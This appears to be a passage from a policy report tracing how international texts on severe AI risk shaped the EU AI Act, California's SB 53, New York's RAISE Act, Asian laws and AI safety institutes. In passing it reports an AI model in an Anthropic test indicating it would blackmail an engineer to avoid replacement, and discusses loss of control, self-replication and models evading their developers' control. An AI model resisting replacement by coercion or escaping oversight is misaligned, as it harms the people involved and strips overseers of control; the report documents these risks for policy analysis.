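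The most direct testimony comes from Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a late 2024 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, she wrote that "the AI Act itself is inspired by" the Hiroshima code. IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations* describes her as lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead members on the Act, while Tech Policy Press' biography, *Laura Caroli*, says she co-led the technical talks.

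She probably meant the rules on the most capable models. She cannot have meant the whole Act, because the Commission proposed it two and a half years before the code existed. Her remark has some weight, since someone who had worked for Parliament might be expected to credit Parliament instead. But she made it in passing, in a paragraph about how much governments were cooperating on AI, and named no provision that would have been different without the code.

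On the day of the G7 agreement, however, the European Commission said in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that it expected the code to "complement, at international level," the binding rules that EU lawmakers were finishing. The Commission was well placed to know, because its president had subscribed to the leaders' statement while its officials were helping to negotiate the Act. This double role also raises the possibility that some of the language the EU took from the G7 was European to begin with. The G7's additions on data protection and democratic values sound European, and under the code developers should address "systemic risks", a term the EU had already used in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December agreement, traces part of the structure of the new rules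 to that law.

### What the words do in law

The binding definition of systemic risk is in Article 3(65), which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. The December draft required both reach and harm. Negotiators later widened the binding definition to require only one of them, but left the copied list almost unchanged.

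One phrase about scope may have got further into the law than any of the risk language. At Bletchley, governments described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Spanish compromise of 28 November already contained this definition. Its source is less certain than the recital's. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* connects the definition with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the Bletchley text and the Act may both have drawn on how companies already described their best models.

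In practice, the Act classifies models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The November compromise set the threshold ten times higher, and none of the three nonbinding texts contains such a threshold.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties refers to the list in the recital. Article 56 requires the AI Office, a part of the Commission, to help produce codes of practice that explain how to comply, "taking into account international approaches". This phrase was also in the November compromise. It gives texts such as the Hiroshima code a small formal role, and it has more legal force in an article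 than it would in a recital. Officials can still take these texts into account and decide against following them.

The resulting Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a developer that complies with the Code is presumed to have met the Act's requirements. Caroli, more carefully, writes that an approved code can have a similar effect, but that only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has accepted, legally creates this presumption. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 some other way.

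The Code requires developers to look for any systemic risk that meets the Act's criteria and always to assess four specified ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three have clear counterparts in recital 110. The Code's entry on loss of control refers to misalignment with human intent and to self-replication, so it retains recognisable language from both Bletchley and the White House. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which scores developers on the Code's risks, includes in its weapons category lowering "the barrier to building or obtaining these weapons", wording close to what the companies had used with the White House three years before. Part of its loss-of-control score comes from forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival.

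But recital 110 also lists bias, discrimination, threats to democratic values and the chain reaction, and none of these became a category that every developer must assess. Early drafts of the Code included risks to fundamental rights. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the third draft moved them to a second group, which developers need to deal with only if they find such a risk. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the firms that build products on it should be responsible. Benifei and several others who had negotiated the Act objected that they had never meant assessing these risks to be voluntary, citing recital 110. The final Code kept the four-item list of risks that every developer must assess.

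This episode is good evidence about the effect of the wording because all the items in the recital have the same legal status. If the recital had determined what developers must assess, discrimination would be on the Code's list alongside weapons. The drafters evidently selected from the recital on other grounds. Article 3(65) may have influenced their choice, since it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that this definition is too narrow, because many kinds of model can cause widespread damage through large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output, and that the EU's platform law identifies systemic risks better.

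The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers who fail to meet them could face fines and restrictions on the EU market, according to interface (2025), a European think tank. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the Act, but mainly in other areas. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, they postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and policing, to December 2027 or August 2028. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* (2026) reported that the rules on foundation models were unchanged and that the Code remained voluntary. The deal does clarify when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a product whose maker also developed the underlying model, according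 to a Council announcement reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. This clarification does not change the systemic risks that developers must assess.

### Would the duties exist without the list?

EU lawmakers would almost certainly have set risk rules for developers of large AI models without the G7 and Bletchley texts. In June 2023, a month before the White House commitments, Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The member governments had begun work on general-purpose AI in 2022, though they wanted to regulate only its high-risk uses. By October 2023, companies were lobbying against a planned tier of stricter rules for the largest models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose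 AI* (2023) urged negotiators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale". The compromise of 28 November required developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but did not list those risks.

The best documented use of the Hiroshima code in the negotiations was as an argument against binding rules. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, dated 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier system. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles the G7 had agreed in the Hiroshima process. Developers would have had to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would have been no sanctions at first, but some might have been added later if companies repeatedly broke the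 codes.

The three governments did not get their way. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, with strict rules for models that pose systemic risks. The governments may still have influenced the form of the rules, since the final Act relies on codes of practice to spell out the duties, though the duties themselves are legally binding. If they had won, the Hiroshima code would have affected European policy far more than it did through recital 110, and regulation would have been weaker. People usually look for a nonbinding text's influence in laws that resemble it, so they would miss this kind of effect.

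The duty to carry out adversarial testing is the most likely exception. It is missing from the November compromise's duties for systemic-risk models but appears in the December draft, together with the list. Red-teaming is prominent in both the White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code, so one of them may have prompted the duty. But by then the idea was also available elsewhere. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, proposed its own compromise, which included mandatory red-teaming for the most important models. It drew on Parliament's position, the G7 code and President Biden's executive order on AI, and traced the red-teaming requirement to the executive order. The EU negotiators may have used any or none of these sources.

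The list could also have mattered later, when the Code's drafters had to decide what counts as a systemic risk, but it probably made little difference for weapons and hacking. Companies had already promised the White House to test for both, and by the end of 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies on dangerous capabilities. Any group of specialists asked to name the main risks of frontier models would have listed these two, and independent experts, some of them from the United States, Canada and Britain, chaired the Code's working groups.

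The case for an effect is stronger for loss of control. When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, self-replication was a hypothetical risk, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out. A developer could have argued that such a risk was too speculative to be "reasonably foreseeable" under Article 3(65). The recital makes that argument harder, because lawmakers named both self-replication and problems of control as risks that need attention. The Bletchley phrase may therefore have given the Code's drafters some legal justification for making loss of control one of the four. This is an inference from the texts, and the experts who chaired the working groups might well have included loss of control anyway.

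Omitting the word "catastrophic" probably did not weaken the Act. Article 3(65) requires only a significant impact on the EU market, which is a much lower threshold than catastrophe. If the negotiators had copied the rest of the Bletchley paragraph, a company might have argued that the Act covered only catastrophic risks and that it could ignore smaller ones.

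## Where did laws outside the EU get their language on severe AI risk?

Lawmakers in California and New York went further than the EU by putting numbers on severe AI risk, in deaths and in dollars. Those numbers originated in the United States. One phrase about risk in California's law goes back to an international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, not to the Declaration they signed there. Japan's government follows an international text most openly, but its AI law does not define severe risk.

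### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful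 human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the conduct as alternatives, but the Act requires both. The risk that a model might escape its developer's control without hurting anyone or destroying anything is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the Act.

The New York legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Its main duty was stricter than California's. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California requires large developers to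 publish their approach to such risks, follow it and report serious incidents, but does not tell them which models to hold back.

No OECD, G7, UN or summit text contains a number of deaths or a sum of damages, so legislators cannot have copied these thresholds from one.

### How California reached its definition

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, published an outline of an AI safety bill, SB 294, in September 2023. That was several weeks before the G7 released the Hiroshima code and governments met at Bletchley. His full bill, SB 1047, followed in early 2024. It covered "critical harms" such as mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

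Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he did not object to its language about catastrophe. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence. Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on how the state should regulate such models, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on their recommendations.

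The definition kept changing while the bill was before the legislature. In July 2025, the threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a model that only assisted in a cyberattack could qualify, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the threshold had dropped to 50 people, but a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. Most of the other changes weakened the bill. Legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributes the narrowing to concerns from the bill's opponents, who included several business associations. Anthropic, which develops frontier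 models, supported the bill.

The committee also names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert report as the bill's models. It mentioned the EU while discussing which developers the law should cover. It was interested in the EU's computing threshold, which is a tenth of California's, and in the EU's power to revise that threshold as technology changes. California's figure of 10²⁶ was already in SB 1047 and, before that, in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The mention of the EU therefore doesn't show that G7 and Bletchley language reached California through the Act, even though EU lawmakers had put some of that language in recital 110.

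The committee relied mostly on researchers and companies for evidence that the dangers were real. It described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an Anthropic test in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It also quoted the 2023 statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The only international document in this discussion is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led and which governments had commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code do not appear.

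### The phrase with an international source

The International AI Safety Report reached SB 53 through the governor's experts. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) "build directly upon" it to describe what AI can do and what could go wrong. They repeat its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They treat some harms, such as scams and biased outputs, as well established. They describe the evidence for others as "unclear but growing". The harms listed in this second group are large-scale effects on jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control".

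In July, Wiener quoted the last part of that list in support of the bill, as evidence of a growing risk of severe harm. The legislature then put that part into the Act's opening findings, where it warned of catastrophe through misuse or malfunction and gave the same three examples: "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The findings omit the category of systemic risks, the effects on jobs and the experts' word "unclear". A passage about the limits of the evidence had become part of the case for a law, though the legislature kept the phrase "there is concern that".

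This wording can be traced through quotations at each step, but it probably had little effect on the law. A finding in an American statute, like a recital in an EU one, creates no duty. The duties depend on the definition, and two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition have close counterparts in SB 1047, which Wiener wrote before the International AI Safety Report existed. SB 1047 did not list the third, evading control, as a separate critical harm. The report may have helped get it into the definition by giving legislators a respectable source for a danger that many people still considered speculative. But companies and researchers were also writing about loss of control by then, so the clause might have appeared anyway.

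The report may have mattered more for its argument. Its contributors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may choose useless rules if it acts early and may be too late if it waits. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and opponents of AI safety laws made the same objection to SB 53. In response, the committee's July analysis quotes the passage on the dilemma on its first page. Bommasani and colleagues quote it too, and conclude that the state should require companies to disclose more, because disclosure produces the missing evidence. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. If the Bletchley summit influenced it, it did so through a follow-up project, not through the word "catastrophic" in the Declaration.

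Bommasani and colleagues directly cite two nonbinding texts, the G7's work and the Seoul company commitments, as precedents for public reporting and as signs of a global consensus on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They don't cite either one for its description of danger, and they add that existing approaches leave important gaps in transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure their weights, but SB 1047, whose text predates the Seoul summit, had also included cybersecurity safeguards.

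None of the Act's findings, definitions or duties on developers mentions an OECD, G7, UN or summit text. In its findings, the legislature credits the governor's experts and the companies, which had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. The Act makes these frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. Developers must explain how they incorporate "international standards", a general term that could include a G7 code but more naturally means technical standards. The only recognisable language from a nonbinding text is in the definition of an AI model, which has nothing to do with risk. The definition uses the OECD's wording, without credit, to describe a system that can "for explicit or implicit objectives, infer" how to generate outputs.

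### New York adopts California's text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It brings some key definitions into line with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that negotiators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of their own provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the act now defines a "large" developer by revenue, as California does.

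New York copied some of California's law almost verbatim. California's emergency services office must leave out of its annual incident report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The New York clause quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* has the same items in the same order. New York is thus an example of legislators actually adopting another text, including its working provisions as well as its descriptions. They had a practical reason to do so, since the same few companies have to comply with both laws.

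Federal policy, however, was moving against state AI regulation. President Trump issued an executive order targeting it only days before Hochul first signed the Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, since that would take Congress or a court, and New York completed its amendments three months later. California had prepared for federal rules by letting its emergency services office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal government could therefore change how these laws work in practice, and no international text has comparable legal force over them.

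### Why G7 rules resemble the Hiroshima code

Policies in other G7 countries are much closer to the Hiroshima code than California's are. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the code with AI rules and guidance in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each jurisdiction, they looked for the documents closest to the code in structure and purpose, then checked how closely the content matched. They found a "significant overlap" and concluded that the code could help companies deal with several regulatory systems at once.

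This alone does not show that the code spread. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members", and CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a version of the same study, says this of all G7 nations. The dates support them. Before the G7 released the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, the White House had announced its voluntary commitments in July, Canada had published a voluntary code for generative AI in September, and the British government had published its guidance on frontier AI safety earlier in October. If negotiators summarise what their governments already do, the text will match those governments' policies even if nobody consults it again.

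Starting from the most similar document in each country makes the resemblance look stronger. Habuka and Socol de la Osa mostly write about what the code could do in future, and were not trying to measure influence. They saw openings for it in Canada's AI and Data Act, the American executive order and the EU's codes of practice. The Canadian bill has since lapsed, and the executive order has been rescinded. They also thought the code was too vague to be of much practical use as it stood, and recommended that the G7 add shared definitions and more detailed risk management.

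### Japan's law and its guidelines

Japan is the exception to this pattern of dates. Its ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, six months after the code, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa say that the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI are "directly integrated" into them. This is a documented link from an international text to a national policy, but the Japanese government helped write both, since Japan chaired the G7 while members were drafting the principles. Developers are also not legally required to follow the guidelines.

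For a time Japan seemed likely to go further. In February 2024 the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of model specifications. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared these measures to the White House commitments and suggested that the code could guide their implementation. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is much lighter. It promotes research and use, calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties. Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the intent of international norms.

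Of the laws considered here, the Japanese Act gives international texts the most explicit role. Article 13 does not name the Hiroshima code, but the code is an obvious candidate for one of the texts it covers, given Japan's part in it. The article directs officials towards issuing more guidance. If the G7 had used stronger language about weapons or loss of control, that language might have entered Japanese guidelines through Article 13, but Japanese companies would still have had no legal duty to act on it.

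### South Korea and China

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Under Article 32, companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as the American figure.

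The timing of the summit is weak evidence that it led to the safety duty, because Korean legislators had been working on AI bills since well before it, though hosting it may well have drawn their attention to large models. Article 32 contains none of the Seoul ministers' language. It does not mention severe risks, weapons or models that evade oversight, and it requires a company to manage "risks" without specifying which ones. As in California, the recognisable borrowing is in the definition of an AI system, which closely follows the OECD's.

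China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its official safety guidance discusses loss of control in unusually vivid terms. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 and which is not law, describes a future risk that AI could acquire resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control and to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

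The 2024 Framework resembles the Bletchley Declaration, but its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese statement that President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese officials may have learned from the discussions at Bletchley, but they did not need the Declaration to raise the subject, and they had a political reason to credit their own text.

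### Documented links and domestic origins

| Law or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Severe risk | Link to an international text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Domestic definition; one finding goes back to the International AI Safety Report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | As first passed: at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages | Domestic; much of the final text comes from California |
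| Japan, AI Promotion Act | In force | Not defined | Documented: Article 13 refers to international norms, and earlier guidelines use the Hiroshima principles |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | Unspecified "risks" above a computing threshold | OECD-style definition of an AI system; none visible in the safety duty |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, revised 2025 | Loss of control and weapons | Credits China's own initiative |

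The American state laws contain the strongest language about catastrophe and draw the least on nonbinding texts. The law with the clearest link to such texts imposes the lightest duties. This may be because a legislature that intends to punish companies needs definitions that will hold up in court, and diplomatic language is too vague for that. A government that prefers voluntary rules can adopt a voluntary code almost unchanged, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted the EU to do with the Hiroshima code.

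## Did international wording set the mandates of AI safety institutes?

A government can set up a testing body much faster than it can pass a law, so the wording of the AI summit texts was more likely to affect AI safety institutes than to affect legislation. Several governments seem to have founded institutes partly because of the summits, but officials explaining the decision usually cited the meetings or other countries' institutes, and seldom what the signatories had written about danger. In 2025 the British and American governments changed their institutes' purposes while remaining signatories of the Bletchley Declaration.

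| Body | Founding decision | Legal basis | Risks named early on | Link to a summit or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Announced 26 October 2023, launched 2 November | Government decision; unit of the science and technology department | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Founding paper cites points agreed at Bletchley |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announced 1 November 2023 | Executive order; part of the standards agency NIST | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | Announced during the Bletchley summit |
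| Japan AI Safety Institute | Decided 21 December 2023, launched 14 February 2024 | Government decision; part of an existing IT agency | None specified | Prime minister cited the British and American institutes |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission decision, then the AI Act | Systemic risks | The Act refers to "international approaches" |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funding announced April 2024, launched November 2024 | Government decision; part of the innovation department | Risks of advanced AI in general | Planned before the Seoul summit |
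| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Government designation of a university research centre | Safety testing in general | Same month as the Seoul summit |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Plan made official May 2024, opened November 2024 | Part of a state research institute; AI Basic Act since 2026 | Harm to life, health and property, under the Act | Plan made official at the Seoul summit |
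| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Part of a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Bias, privacy and deepfakes, in early projects | India signed at Bletchley and joined the Seoul ministers' statement, but not the Seoul agreement on safety science |

### The first two institutes

The British government announced its AI safety institute six days before the Bletchley Declaration, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute was a continuation of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and given an initial £100 million.

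The government's list of risks was also older than the Declaration. In a speech in late October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned of AI-supported weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and, in the most extreme case, humanity losing control of AI, according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*. The same subjects appear in the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It lists four areas for testing: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control.

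The paper cites the summit on two points of substance: developers and deployers of AI share responsibility for safety, and governments should share test results with other countries where they can. Neither point describes a danger. The paper's passage on risks does mention "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences", but as the view of some experts, and it refers readers to a paper the government had published in October.

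The US government signed the Declaration on the day it announced its own institute, but the announcement has little in common with the Declaration. The press release, the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), does not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The institute would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, to support duties that President Biden's executive order had given the department earlier that week. The department noted that the announcement coincided with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's attendance at Bletchley, so the summit may well have affected the date, but the institute's tasks came from the executive order.

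### Japan's reasons

Japan is a better test because it decided after Bletchley, and its government published what the prime minister said. The minutes of the meeting on 21 December 2023, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office, show Fumio Kishida first promising guidelines for businesses, which he explicitly based on the G7's Hiroshima agreement. He then announced the institute, saying that international awareness of AI safety was growing, that Britain and the United States had created research bodies, and that Japan needed one that could work with them. Kishida was therefore willing to credit an international text when he relied on one, but he did not credit one for the institute.

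Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choices affect another's. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), also fits this explanation. The ministry gave "growing international interests about the AI safety" as the reason for the launch and listed working with the American and British institutes as one of three provisional tasks. The other two concerned standards and methods for evaluating safety, and the ministry didn't specify a particular danger.

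Later Japanese accounts give the summit a larger role. A presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) places its founding after "the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Office to strengthen the institute, calls the Bletchley summit the occasion for the British and American institutes as well. Crediting the event is reasonable, since Sunak announced his institute in the week before the summit and launched it on the last day. Neither document credits the Declaration's description of risk.

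The Bletchley Declaration's concerns about biotechnology and cyberattacks did not determine what the Japanese institute did either. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) defines AI safety as a "human-centric" matter of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which is closer to the OECD Principles than to the Declaration. In its 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office said the institute had produced only guides for companies because it had too few people and too little money to evaluate models itself. It had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, while the British institute had more than 200.

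Japan's plan now includes tests of whether AI can help someone make chemical or biological weapons, as well as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. Japan had signed the Declaration two and a half years earlier. Since then, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told ministers to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain", and the government had provided 8.8 billion yen in a supplementary budget. New models also added urgency. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the government drafted a revision of its national AI plan after only six months, with attention to cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

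### Who built an institute after Bletchley?

South Korea's decision to create an institute was the one most influenced by a summit. 유, 노 and colleagues, at the country's Software Policy & Research Institute, write that the Bletchley summit brought other governments into work on AI safety. They add that South Korea made its plan for an institute official when it co-hosted the next summit in Seoul. Hosting gives a government a deadline and public attention, whatever the communiqué contains.

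For other countries, the evidence is mostly about timing. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts Singapore's institute and the safety unit in the EU's AI Office among the measures governments took after Bletchley. But the EU needed an office to enforce the AI Act anyway. India founded its institute fourteen months after signing the Bletchley Declaration, without having joined the Seoul agreement on safety science.

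A second Bletchley document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more closely connected to the institutes. It is the chair's summary of a meeting on the summit's last day, where a smaller group of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with leading AI companies. According to the summary, the governments planned to invest in "public sector capability for testing" and other safety research, as far as their circumstances allowed. Britain offered to help other countries develop their own testing capability. The summary refers to risks to national security, public safety and society much more plainly than the Declaration does.

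Comparing the testing group with the other signatories gives a rough idea of how much the Declaration's wording mattered. Twenty-nine governments, counting the EU as one, originally agreed to the phrase about catastrophic harm. Eleven of them were in the testing group, and nine of those eleven belonged to the network of institutes that started work a year later. Germany and Italy did not belong, although the European Commission did. Of the other eighteen, only Kenya joined. Agreeing to the phrase was, on its own, a poor predictor of having an institute or similar office ready to join.

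The testing summary didn't necessarily cause the institutes. The group consisted of wealthy governments that were already close partners, several of them with major AI developers, and Britain and the United States had announced their institutes before the meeting. The summary probably recorded what many of them intended to do. It may have made those intentions harder to abandon, but the qualification about each country's circumstances left governments wide discretion.

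### The Seoul Statement and the network

The same ten countries and the EU met again at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 and agreed on the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They praised the creation of safety institutes and expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They also listed possible joint steps, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests. The Statement names no specific danger, so strong language about risk cannot explain any effect it had.

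The Seoul Statement declared an ambition to create an international network of AI safety institutes, and officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network six months later, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Atlantic Council overstates the Statement's role when it writes that the Statement "establishes" the network. But the network's mission statement, reproduced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), opens by "affirming and building on" the Seoul text. This is the clearest case among the institutes of a nonbinding text leading to something that might otherwise not exist, though the American and British institutes had planned from the start to work with each other.

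Members divided the early work into three tracks: reducing the risks of synthetic content, jointly testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. Japan and Singapore led a session on testing models in several languages. This is a practical problem for both countries, but none of the summit texts describes it as a severe risk. The members' institutes still differ a great deal. Japan's Cabinet Office distinguishes three approaches in its 2026 plan: Britain and the United States build testing expertise inside government, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and research communities.

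MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025. The new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and reports that Britain would coordinate the network.

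The members' work on AI evaluations continued. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes their discussions before the AI summit in India, and the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* announces a document on good testing practice from a later meeting in Seoul. The British institute now justifies this work partly by saying that it supports trust in AI and AI adoption. The Seoul Statement's wording was broad enough to allow the new name and emphasis without amendment.

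### New names and new lists of risks

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Both countries had changed government since the Bletchley summit.

| Subject | At founding, 2023 | At renaming, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: weapons, hacking and crime | Cybercrime, chemical and biological misuse, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
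| UK: bias and discrimination | Part of one of the four testing areas | Excluded |
| UK: loss of control | One of the four testing areas | Missing from the press release, but in the minister's letter |
| US: weapons and hacking | Not named | "Cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| US: AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not named |
| US: foreign AI | Cooperation with allies' institutes | Tests of adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors |

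Bias mitigation is the clearest example of a signed commitment that made no difference. The Bletchley signatories had listed it among the issues governments needed to address, and British officials included it in the institute's founding paper the next day. Fifteen months later, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, moved the subject to other programmes in the department. He did not need to explain the change to the other signatories, because the Declaration assigned no tasks to any institute.

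The new US mandate names biological and cyber risks, the two areas that especially concerned the Bletchley signatories. The original announcement had named neither. The Bletchley Declaration is an unlikely cause of this change, because the administration that made it was less interested in international rules than the previous one. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave CAISI the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The administration probably named these risks because weapons and hacking suited its emphasis on national security.

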